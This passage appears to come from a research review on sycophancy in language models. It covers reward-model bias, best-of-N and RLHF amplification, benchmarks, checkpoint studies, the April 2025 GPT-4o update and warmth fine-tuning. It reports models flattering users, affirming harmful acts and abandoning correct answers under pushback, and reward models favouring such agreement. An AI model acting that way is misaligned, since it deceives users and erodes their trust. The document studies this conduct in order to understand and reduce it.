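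Ordinary best-of-N can multiply a response's probability by at most N, whereas exponential reweighting has no such limit and can make an extremely rare response common if its reward is high enough. This matters when the reward model makes occasional huge errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) simulated rewards as true quality plus an independent error, and selected the highest-reward sample from up to 65,536. When the errors came from a Lévy distribution, whose extreme values are so large that its variance is infinite, the true quality of the selected samples never rose significantly above zero. With less extreme errors, best-of-N is safer than training. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, best-of-N avoids the severe failures to which KL-regularised RLHF is prone. An experiment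 with best-of-N may therefore miss effects of rare high rewards that would appear in a trained model.

### Testing the direction of change

Shapira and colleagues used best-of-N to test whether the sign of the reward gap predicts the direction of change. They split the prompts by whether the gap was positive or negative in their earlier audit, where they had measured it on responses that a model was instructed to write. The questions came from trivia, common misconceptions and algebra problems.

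They then sampled N ordinary responses to each prompt from a different model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They used the reward model that had produced the gaps to pick the highest-scoring response. As N increased, the selected responses agreed with the user more often in the positive-gap group and less often in the negative-gap group, as the theory predicts for weak optimisation.

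Some of this was predictable, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the responses. It is more informative that the gap carried over from responses one model was instructed to write to ordinary responses from another. The average reward also predicted the winners well enough, even though best-of-N depends on the top of the reward distribution. However, in one of the prompt templates listed in the appendix, the user suggests the correct answer. If prompts from that template were counted, some of the agreement was not sycophantic.

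The paper also compares the supervised model with a version trained further with PPO, which was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This fits amplification, but it is a weaker test than the best-of-N comparison because a single overall rate cannot show whether agreement rose on the positive-gap prompts and fell on the others. The paper also does not say that the PPO training used the reward model that sorted the prompts.

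The factor p(1 − p) may explain how agreement could rise overall even though correction earned the higher average reward on roughly 60 to 70% of prompts. It gives more weight to prompts on which the base policy is divided. Suppose the gap is +0.41 on 35 of 100 prompts, where the model agrees half the time, and −0.41 on the other 65, where it agrees 5% of the time. At β = 1, agreement rises to 60% in the first group and falls to 3.4% in the second. Average agreement still rises, from 20.8% to 23.2%. The share of prompts with a positive gap is therefore not enough to predict the overall effect. It is unknown whether this happened in the PPO model.

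### Evidence from preference training

Other experiments also show that optimisation can increase or decrease sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* applied best-of-N sampling with Claude 2's reward model and found that feedback sycophancy increased while other forms decreased. Reinforcement learning also increased only some forms. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accordingly interprets the theory of Shapira and colleagues to mean that the direction depends on bias in the comparison data, not that RLHF always increases sycophancy.

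*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a sign test during training. The study used OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study initially answered correctly. The user then objected in one of 11 ways. The model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO.

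About half of the DPO data came from delta learning, in which a strong model writes every preferred response and a weak model writes every rejected one. The reward that best fits these labels is the logarithm of the ratio of the strong model's probability of writing a given response to the weak model's. If the strong model is more sycophantic, this reward favours agreement, although nobody chose it for that reason. The strong model here, Qwen3-32B, was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the weak one, Qwen3-0.6B.

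When Blank and colleagues trained on the delta-learning pairs alone, the sycophancy rate reached 35%. When they used the same prompts and responses but swapped the preferred and rejected labels, the rate fell to 0.6%, well below the 12% before DPO, so reversing the reward reversed the effect. Across 15 models trained with different pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. However, the labels were based on which model had written each response rather than on human ratings, so the experiment supports the claim that rewarding sycophancy increases it, but not the claim that human ratings reward it.

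The result also shows a limitation of treating each prompt separately. Only 4% of the conversations in the full DPO dataset had more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in just 11 examples, none of which rewarded sycophantic agreement. The model must have generalised from other prompts to the situation in the test. A reward gap measured on one kind of prompt may therefore not predict how training on a broad mixture will change the model's responses to that kind of prompt. The same uncertainty applies when extending findings from text to images.

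The data matter as much as the algorithm. Tülu 3, another open model, became slightly less sycophantic during its official DPO stage. When Blank and colleagues repeated that stage with delta-learning responses, the model's sycophancy rate more than doubled. Yang and colleagues found the same contrast between the official versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 on SycEval, using mathematical and medical questions. The rate of regressive changes rose from 60.5% to 63.8% during OLMo 3's preference stage, but fell from 50.9% to 45.1% during Tülu 3's.

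Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tracked how the effect of their AI judges' grading instructions changed during training. After 10 training steps, emphasising values such as supportiveness produced only 0.34 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. The difference grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 at the end of training, after 1,000. The rate of inappropriate agreement was 37.9% with a neutral judge, 39.9% on average when the values were emphasised, and 36.9% when they were suppressed. Because the researchers picked values likely to encourage sycophancy, these figures illustrate how a bias grows under optimisation but are not an estimate of its usual size.

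## What tests of chat models show about sycophancy and its origin in training

Researchers test a finished chat model for sycophancy by comparing its answer to a neutral question with its answer when the user reveals a belief. Many such tests have found sycophancy, but they can't show which stage of training caused it. To find out, researchers need versions of the model saved at successive stages, which few developers release.

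### The four tests of SycophancyEval

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* introduced SycophancyEval and used its four tests on five assistants from 2023: Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Claude 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2. Their developers had used human feedback to train all five. Shapira and colleagues later used SycophancyEval's questions to audit reward models.

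In the feedback test, researchers asked assistants to comment on a poem, an argument or a solution to a mathematics problem. They repeated each request with the user saying that they liked, disliked, had written or had not written the text. GPT-4 then judged whether the comments had become more positive. The assistants tended to praise a text more when the user said they liked it or had written it, and to criticise it more when the user said they disliked it.

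In the "Are you sure?" test, the assistant answers a question, the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the assistant gives a final answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. An assistant can apologize without changing its answer, so the researchers counted changed answers separately. They found that assistants also abandoned correct answers, including some they had said they were highly confident in. However, the user in this test doesn't suggest another answer, so a model that gives way isn't endorsing any particular claim. It may be guessing again because the objection suggests its first answer was wrong.

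Another test adds a weak suggestion to the question, such as "I think the answer is Nitrogen, but I'm really not sure". GPT-4 correctly named hydrogen as the missing element in sodium bicarbonate when the user made no suggestion, but agreed when the user suggested nitrogen. The largest drop in accuracy from wrong suggestions was 27 percentage points, in Llama 2, and GPT-4 was the most robust of the five models. This test is the closest to factual sycophancy as defined here, because the neutral question shows what the model would have answered without the suggestion.

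The last test uses 15 famous poems that the assistants could attribute correctly when asked. In 300 prompts, the user credits a poem to the wrong poet and asks for an analysis. In one, the user credits John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, and Claude 2 analysed it as a poem by Plath. A response counts as sycophantic if it mentions only the wrong poet. The user doesn't ask who wrote the poem, so the test measures whether the assistants correct the mistake unprompted, which they frequently failed to do.

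### Newer models and longer conversations

Later benchmarks apply more pressure, and their results depend heavily on how they apply it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, notes that SycEval uses rebuttals at four levels of strength, while SYCON-Bench counts how many rounds of pushback a model withstands before it concedes. Each benchmark sets its own number of turns, content of the pushback and rule for whether the user names an answer, so their rates are not comparable. The audit also cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which models changed 46% of their answers after a bare "are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven classification tasks. That figure measures instability in general, because it includes answers that were wrong at first.

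*FIGS* (2026) tested eight more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It used 390 conversations that invite sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserves some validation. With an ordinary system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the models were often sycophantic but rarely failed to give deserved validation. Seven of the eight failed to give it in at most 5.5% of cases.

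In that study, 94% of the cited failures, and 99% of the most severe ones, came after the model's first reply. This is partly because a long conversation has several replies after the first. But a test that ended after one reply would still have missed nearly all of these failures.

A system prompt telling the models to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight. It also made seven of them significantly worse at giving deserved validation, and about half of these new failures were severe. The level of sycophancy in current chat models therefore depends on their instructions as well as their training.

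### Affirmation in personal advice

The largest comparison with human behaviour concerns social sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen explicitly affirmed something the user had done or planned to do. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

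Despite the wording, this number appears to be a difference in percentage points. The article does not explain how the 49 was calculated, but it gives 48% for general requests for advice. The preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, lists the counts behind that 48%. The models affirmed the user in 77% to 94% of cases, with a mean of 87.4%, compared with 39.1% for human respondents. The difference is 48.3 points, and the models affirmed users more than twice as often as humans did. A relative increase of 49% over the human rate would give 58%, which is below the rate of every model tested.

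Cheng and colleagues based these percentages only on responses that explicitly approved or disapproved, because human annotators could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. This excluded 57% to 86% of responses, depending on the model, and 69% of the human ones. As a share of all responses, explicit approval came to about 40% for DeepSeek, 19% for GPT-4o and 12% for humans. Most models still affirm users more than people do on this measure, but the size of the difference changes, and Mistral-7B and Qwen were no more approving than people.

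The study also used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had blamed the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average. Because the researchers selected only posts of this kind, any error a model made had to be in the writer's favour. On a third set, statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, the models endorsed the act in 47% of explicit responses on average, ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. The tests took place between March and August 2025, and the models tested are now several generations old.

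Three experiments with 2,405 participants examined how people respond to such advice. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Hidden instructions made the model treat the person's conduct as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the approving version were more convinced afterwards that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they trusted it more, rated its responses 9% higher in quality, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

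In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and read a single reply. The results were similar. Participants who believed the reply came from a human trusted its source more than those who believed it came from an AI, but the approving reply shifted both groups' judgment about equally.

None of the experiments included a neutral reply. They compared approval with a model that told people they were in the wrong, so the results show that people prefer approval to disapproval, but people may not prefer it to a balanced answer. The experiments are still relevant to training because the raters were in the position of the user, as they are when a chat service collects ratings from its customers. Cheng and colleagues think that optimising for such ratings has probably already made models more sycophantic, but they did not train a model to test this.

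### The dispute over base models

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence that preference training is not the only source of sycophancy. In their tests, which Yang and colleagues later reused, a user describes their background and beliefs and then asks the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or research on language processing. A model unaffected by the user's views should agree with the user about half the time. Larger models agreed much more often than smaller ones. The number of RLHF steps made little difference, and large pretrained models were sycophantic even with no RLHF steps.

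A replication on OpenAI's models, using the questions about language research, produced different results. The original GPT-3 base model, davinci, agreed with the user 49% of the time, and a later base model, code-davinci-002, agreed 57% of the time. Two models with further training, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, agreed 95% and 93% of the time. OpenAI had used PPO only for text-davinci-003, so reinforcement learning was not necessary for the high agreement rates. In a later run, the base version of GPT-4 agreed 56.7% of the time.

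One possible explanation is that Anthropic's model with no RLHF steps was not a pure base model. In the company's earlier work, RLHF started from a model trained to imitate how it behaved when given 14 sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. Such a model might have picked up the assistant's agreeableness before any preference training began. It is uncertain whether the 2022 tests used a model like this. The two companies' pretraining data may also have differed.

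Newer base models fall between these extremes. Yang and colleagues ran the tests on three open model families. The base models agreed with the user 71% to 72% of the time, well above chance, so pretraining alone can produce some of the behaviour. The finished models agreed 92% to 94% of the time, so later training added to it.

### Following three models through training

Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy at four points in the training of each model family. They used SycEval to test for yielding to factual rebuttals, the tests by Perez and colleagues for agreement with users' opinions, and ELEPHANT for social sycophancy. The table gives the percentage of responses that counted as sycophantic.

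| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual (SycEval) | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion (Perez) | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
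| Social (ELEPHANT) | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy rate in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Three of those four were in OLMo 3, the model whose preference data came partly from delta learning. Social sycophancy rose by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning, then barely changed. Yang and colleagues conclude from this that preference training plays a secondary and inconsistent role.

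The factual results are harder to interpret. Base models had the highest rates, but they are poor at holding a conversation, so they may lose a correct answer for reasons other than deference. SmolLM3 was trained on selected data, a stage called mid-training, before supervised fine-tuning. Its rate rose from 24.5% after mid-training to 53.4% after fine-tuning. Comparing only the base and fine-tuned versions would show a fall and miss this rise.

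Reinforcement learning without human ratings may also contribute to sycophancy. OLMo 3's agreement with opinions increased most, by 11.7 points, in its last training stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. This reward does not obviously favour agreement, and the cause of the increase is unknown.

How much preference training appears to increase sycophancy can depend on the test. OLMo 3's sycophancy rate more than doubled during DPO in the experiment by Blank and colleagues, but rose by only 3.3 points when Yang and colleagues used SycEval. They used SycEval's full range of rebuttals, from simple disagreement to arguments that cite a source, and a model that already yields to most of these may have less room to get worse. The difference may also come from the questions, since SycEval's were mathematical and medical.

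Yang and colleagues report that, after supervised fine-tuning, every model had at least 85% of its final sycophancy score. But on the opinion tests, a model that ignored the user would still score about 50%. If we count only agreement above that level, OLMo 3's share after supervised fine-tuning falls from 85% to 68%. Even by this measure, most of its sycophancy was present before preference training.

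Yang and colleagues also compared the training data. Supervised fine-tuning used about 43 times as many examples as preference training in SmolLM3, 17 times as many in OLMo 3 and 7 times as many in Tülu 3. Since the two kinds of data evoked the models' internal pattern for sycophancy to a broadly similar degree, fine-tuning gave the models far more exposure to it. But in preference training a model learns from the difference between two responses, so it also matters which response evokes the pattern more. In all three families the preferred responses did, so by this measure the preference data favoured sycophancy.

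The measure may partly detect a friendly tone, because the highest-scoring datasets tended to involve personas, subjective topics and cheerful words such as "pleased" and "glad", while drier factual data scored low. The researchers also did not retrain any model without the high-scoring datasets, so they could not show that these datasets caused the sycophancy.

Human preferences may also have entered the fine-tuning data indirectly, because frontier models that had already been through preference training wrote a sizable share of it. If that training made them sycophantic, a new model could learn sycophancy by imitating them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. As a preliminary check, they scored a separate dataset of human preferences, which evoked the pattern less than either kind of training data did. The study is strong evidence that these three models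 were sycophantic before their own preference training, but it doesn't rule out human ratings as an earlier source.

### Optimising against Claude 2's reward model

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers studied the reward model used to train Claude 2. They generated 32 responses to each prompt with a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and had the reward model choose the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. As it chose from more responses, feedback sycophancy increased, but the chosen responses became less likely to adopt the user's suggested answer or repeat the user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

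Feedback sycophancy also rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, and this time so did the tendency to repeat the wrong attribution. Best-of-N sampling with the same reward model had reduced this error. The two procedures started from different models. Best-of-N also selects among answers to the test prompt itself, whereas reinforcement learning trains the model on a broad mixture of other prompts. Either difference could explain the reversal, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

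The researchers also tested a modified reward model by starting each conversation it scored with a request for truthful answers and the assistant's agreement to give them. In best-of-N sampling, the responses this model scored highest were consistently less sycophantic than those the original scored highest.

In a much harder test, Claude 2's reward model chose among 4,096 attempts at a sycophantic response to each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, the response it chose was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25%, and presumably no lower because some sets of samples contained no truthful response. Claude 2's reward model did favour truth to some extent, since choosing from more samples reduced sycophancy, but it often chose a sycophantic response when a truthful one was available.

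Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so the researchers infer that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. They add that reinforcement learning should have removed the sycophancy if the reward model strongly penalized it, but it did not. Sycophancy that began earlier can therefore persist partly because preference training fails to remove it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

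The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product followed a change in training rewards. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

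OpenAI first blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI normally combines several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how memory was used and included fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

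OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway, giving the evaluations and the trial users more weight than the testers, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

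The episode fits the explanation from preference training well. The new signal came from users rating replies to their own messages, the kind of labelling that Shapira and colleagues expect to produce the most sycophancy. Both the trial and the reward relied on what users liked at the time, which is why the trial gave the wrong result and may be why the reward did too. Cheng and colleagues later found the same preference in their experiments.

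OpenAI's update is weak evidence about what causes sycophancy, because the company changed several things at once and published no results from versions with only one of the changes. We therefore can't tell from the public record how much the thumbs ratings mattered. OpenAI said only that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also gave no sycophancy rates from before and after the update. Most of the behaviour it described was social sycophancy, so we learn little about whether the model became more willing to accept false claims. If the primary reward signal really had been restraining sycophancy, the effect of rewards depends on which ones a developer uses and how it weights them.

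### Warmth training without preference ratings

A model can also become more sycophantic through training that does not involve rating its answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models to sound warmer: two versions of Llama, one each of Mistral and Qwen, and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 responses, and told GPT-4o to rewrite each response more warmly, adding empathy and validating language without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained the five models to imitate the rewritten responses through supervised fine-tuning.

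The researchers compared the original and warm models on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. Warmth training increased errors by 7.43 percentage points on average when the user expressed no belief or emotion. The increase ranged from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medical questions. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is higher than any of these averages.

When the user suggested a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was largest, at 12.1 points, when the user also expressed an emotion. Of the emotions tested, sadness had the strongest effect, widening the gap to 11.9 points even when the user suggested no answer. The gap was already about 7 points on plain questions, so most of the harm was a general loss of accuracy. The user's false belief added roughly 4 points, and this is the part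 we can attribute to increased sycophancy.

Several checks make it unlikely that the fine-tuning simply damaged the models. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm responses were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

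In the most useful check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Fine-tuning on these conversations did not in itself make models less accurate, so the style of the responses seems to have mattered. Ibrahim and colleagues note that warm and cold responses may also have differed in other ways. They checked only 50 of the warm rewrites by hand, so some of the others may have weakened a correction as well as softening its tone. Asking models to be warm through a system prompt had an effect similar to that of warm fine-tuning, but smaller and less consistent.

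The experiment shows that a developer can increase sycophancy without rewarding agreement or collecting new preference judgments. Ibrahim and colleagues offer two possible reasons. People often avoid disagreement when they are being warm, so a model may learn from ordinary text to associate the two. Alternatively, human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness during earlier preference training, and the fine-tuning may have strengthened what the models had already learned.

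The results don't show which of these explanations is right, because the developers of all five models had already post-trained them, and post-training for chat models usually includes preference training. Warmth training on a base model would be a better test. If it produced the same loss of accuracy, the link between warmth and agreement would have to come from pretraining or from the warm examples.

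## Whether models seek approval or trust their context too much

Models can be sycophantic well before preference training begins, but the timing does not show what they have learned. A sycophantic model may have learned to win the user's approval, or it may give too much weight to almost any claim in its prompt, including the user's. Either tendency would lead it to drop a correct answer when a user objects. To tell them apart, researchers vary who makes the claim and who will read the answer.

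### Two explanations of deference

According to the approval-seeking explanation, which builds on the evidence about ratings, preference training teaches a model to accommodate the person it is talking to, even when it could give the correct answer. Some researchers call this social reward hacking because the model earns high ratings by pleasing people instead of answering well.

Itai Shapira, Myra Cheng and Hadas Orgad propose a different explanation in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. Models often need to revise their answers in response to documents, tool results and corrections. Shapira and colleagues argue that factual sycophancy is a failure of this useful process.

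The two explanations can both be true. In-context updating describes how a model handles a claim, while approval-seeking is partly a theory of where the behaviour came from. Preference training could have taught models to overvalue what users tell them. Experiments on trained models can test whether deference depends on the user's identity or presence, but they provide less evidence about its origin.

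### The same claim from different sources

Shapira and colleagues tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5) on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions from many subjects. They kept the questions a model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer. To make the wrong answer tempting, they chose the most plausible one according to another model, Llama 3.3 70B.

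The researchers then varied who endorsed the wrong answer. In some prompts the user believed it, and in others it came from a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several experts who agreed independently, or a lookup tool the model had called. Every kind of source led models to abandon correct answers, and credible sources did this much more often than the user's own belief. When the prompt gave a source's past accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%, models followed the source more often as the figure rose.

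An approval-seeking model could also behave this way, because a user who quotes a professor probably believes the professor. To test this, the researchers had the user and another source endorse different wrong answers in the same prompt and then swapped the answers between them. When models changed their answers, they more often sided with the source the prompt presented as more trustworthy, in many cases by a large margin. A model that mainly sought approval would more often have sided with the user.

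However, most of these sources existed only in the user's message. A model that followed the professor still took the user's word for what the professor had said. A user's report that a lookup tool had returned an answer swayed most models nearly as much as a real tool result. The models responded to how strong the evidence sounded, but the experiment does not show that they questioned whether it existed.

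Models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, such as a friend. Approval-seeking predicts this difference. In-context updating is also consistent with it if models treat a friend's second-hand opinion as weaker evidence than the user's own.

Other findings are harder to reconcile with the idea that models weigh evidence. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a user's stated level of expertise had a negligible effect on deference. The models' internal representations of prompts with different levels of expertise overlapped, while prompts containing an opinion formed distinct clusters. Models may therefore defer more to a professor the user mentions than to a user who claims to be a professor, but this comparison is tentative because the studies tested different generations of models.

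In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) showed models the same arguments in different ways. They collected multiple-choice questions on which two models had given conflicting answers. In one condition, a model saw the other model's answer as a user's rebuttal of its own. In another, it saw both answers side by side and chose the more accurate one. Models endorsed the competing answer more often when it was presented as a user's rebuttal.

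The content of the argument cannot explain this difference. Unlike a side-by-side comparison, a rebuttal indicates that somebody is dissatisfied with the model's answer, and the rebuttal comes last in the prompt. Kim and Khashabi also found that casual objections with little or no justification swayed models more than formal critiques did. The formal critiques included an explicit request to assess the new material alongside the model's earlier analysis, which may have encouraged closer scrutiny.

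### Replacing the user with a private grader

A user both makes claims and reads the answer. Shapira and colleagues separated these roles by telling models who would read their answers. In one condition, the user would see the answer and might respond. In the other, only an independent grader would see it, and the user could never find out what it was. The user's false claim made models adopt the wrong answer more often, by a similar amount in both conditions.

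Two checks confirmed that the models understood from the instructions who would receive the response and could use that information when it mattered. The models answered questions about the recipient, and they played a small game in which one option earned points only if the user received the response and another earned a fixed number regardless.

The result is evidence against the idea that the model tailors each reply to please its reader, but preference training could still be the cause of the sycophancy. This training makes rewarded responses more probable, and need not give the model a goal of winning approval. If a model was rewarded for agreeing in ordinary conversations, where the user always sees the answer, nothing in training would have taught it to stop when the user was absent, so the habit could persist even when only a private grader sees the answer.

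The design also limits what the comparison can detect, because the instructions in both conditions stated that only factual correctness affected the model's score. A model calculating how to earn the highest score therefore had no reason to flatter the user in either condition. A condition in which the user's approval determined the score would make the test more informative.

### How much a user's word should count

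To say that a model gives a claim too much weight, we need a standard for the right amount. Bayes' rule provides one. For a question with two possible answers, the odds that the model's answer is right should change as follows when the user disagrees:

new odds = old odds × P(user disagrees if the model is right) / P(user disagrees if the model is wrong).

Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer, and a user who is right 60% of the time disagrees. The user would disagree 40% of the time if the model were right and 60% of the time if it were wrong. The odds that the model is right therefore fall from 9 to 1 to 9 × 0.4/0.6, or 6 to 1, so its confidence should fall only to about 86%. The model should keep its answer and, at most, mention that it is slightly less sure. It should switch only if the user is right more than 90% of the time.

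This calculation assumes that the user's errors are independent of the model's, so that the user is right 60% of the time whether or not the model is. That assumption often fails. Suppose the same questions tend to mislead both, and the user is right on only 30% of the questions the model gets wrong but 63% of those it gets right. The user's overall accuracy is still 60%, but a disagreement should raise the model's confidence to about 92%. Conversely, if users tend to object only when they know better, an objection deserves more weight than their average accuracy suggests.

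In ordinary conversation the user's accuracy is unknown, so Shapira and colleagues treat Bayes' rule as an ideal, not as a description of how models work. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) removed this uncertainty in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* by telling models how accurate the advice was. Models chose between two latitudes for a city, then received advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers measured confidence from the probabilities that a model assigned to the two answers.

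Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice, which departs from Bayes' rule. The advice came from another model, so this oversensitivity to contradiction does not require a user to please. The models could also stick to their original answers. When Gemma 3 12B could see its original answer, it changed that answer in 13.1% of cases on average, compared with 32.5% when the researchers hid it.

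*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compared how far models move towards an opinion when it comes from the user and when it comes from a third party. The researchers asked models for the probability that a conversation would end in a certain way, that an action was moral or that a custom was acceptable in a given country. The prompt contained no opinion, the opinion of a named third party, or the same opinion from the user. The table gives the average movement towards that opinion in log-odds. The last column gives the accuracy that would justify the total movement under Bayes' rule, assuming independent errors.

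| Model | Shift for a third party | Extra shift for the user | Total shift | Accuracy that would justify the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 65% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 54% |

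All six models moved significantly further for the user than for the third party, although the two parts do not add up exactly for every model. This supports a user-specific effect, but its size varies widely between models. The two small Llama models moved almost entirely because the opinion was the user's, while GPT-4o mini moved mostly in response to an opinion, regardless of whose it was. The estimates also depend on the method. When Atwell and colleagues sampled each probability five times, the extra shift for Llama 3.2 1B fell from 1.16 to 0.35.

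Claude Haiku 4.5 moved about as far as it should for a user who is right 54% of the time. Many users are at least that reliable about some subjects, so the shift alone doesn't show that the model trusted the user too much. Its larger shift for the user than for the third party is more suspicious, because nothing in the prompt suggested that the user knew more.

Atwell and colleagues also checked whether models' final probabilities followed from their own stated starting beliefs and their assessment of the evidence. The user's opinion generally pushed a model further from the Bayesian answer if the model had overreacted to the evidence, and closer, by accident, if it had underreacted. The Bayesian answer gives the opinion no weight, so this comparison cannot show how much weight an opinion deserves. Even without an opinion, models' estimates typically missed the Bayesian answer by 20 to 45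 percentage points, so sycophancy explains only part of their inconsistency.

*Pander Score* removes prompts that supply new evidence, so it doesn't need to estimate the user's accuracy. It measures how far a model's expressed support for a claim moves with the user's apparent belief, again in log-odds. A score of 20 means the model's support moves about a fifth as far as the user's belief. Among leading models in August 2026, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from 1 (indistinguishable from zero) for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

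All 18 models in the benchmark scored higher when the user assigned a task that assumed the claim was true, such as writing a report, than when the user asked about the claim. Claude Fable 5's score rose to 19 and GLM-5.2's to 70. Including a claim in a task adds no evidence for it, so weighing evidence does not explain the increase. A habit of completing tasks as given could explain it, even if the models were not seeking approval.

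### Epistemic vigilance

Psychologists and philosophers use the term epistemic vigilance for people's ability to judge the source and content of what others tell them. A vigilant listener accepts well-supported claims and rejects unsupported ones, so vigilance differs from general distrust. Wu, Liu and Oktar (2025) describe one part of vigilance as motivational vigilance, or attention to people's reasons for saying something. Shapira and colleagues describe factual sycophancy as a lapse in epistemic vigilance. They cite *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* by Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026), which uses the concept to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs.

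A model can resist false claims without being vigilant. To test for this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that models initially got wrong and had the user or a credible source suggest the right answer. Averaged over helpful and misleading suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time, but it also adopted a credible source's position only 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%.

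Opus 5 was therefore much less sycophantic, but it distinguished less between users and credible sources. Its adoption rate rose by only 6 percentage points when a credible source replaced the user, while Sonnet 5's rose by 20. Opus 5 may have been more confident in its initial answers, which would make it less likely to change them regardless of the source. To address this, the researchers compared each model with itself before and after simple measures to reduce sycophancy. After these measures, the models deferred less to both users and credible sources.

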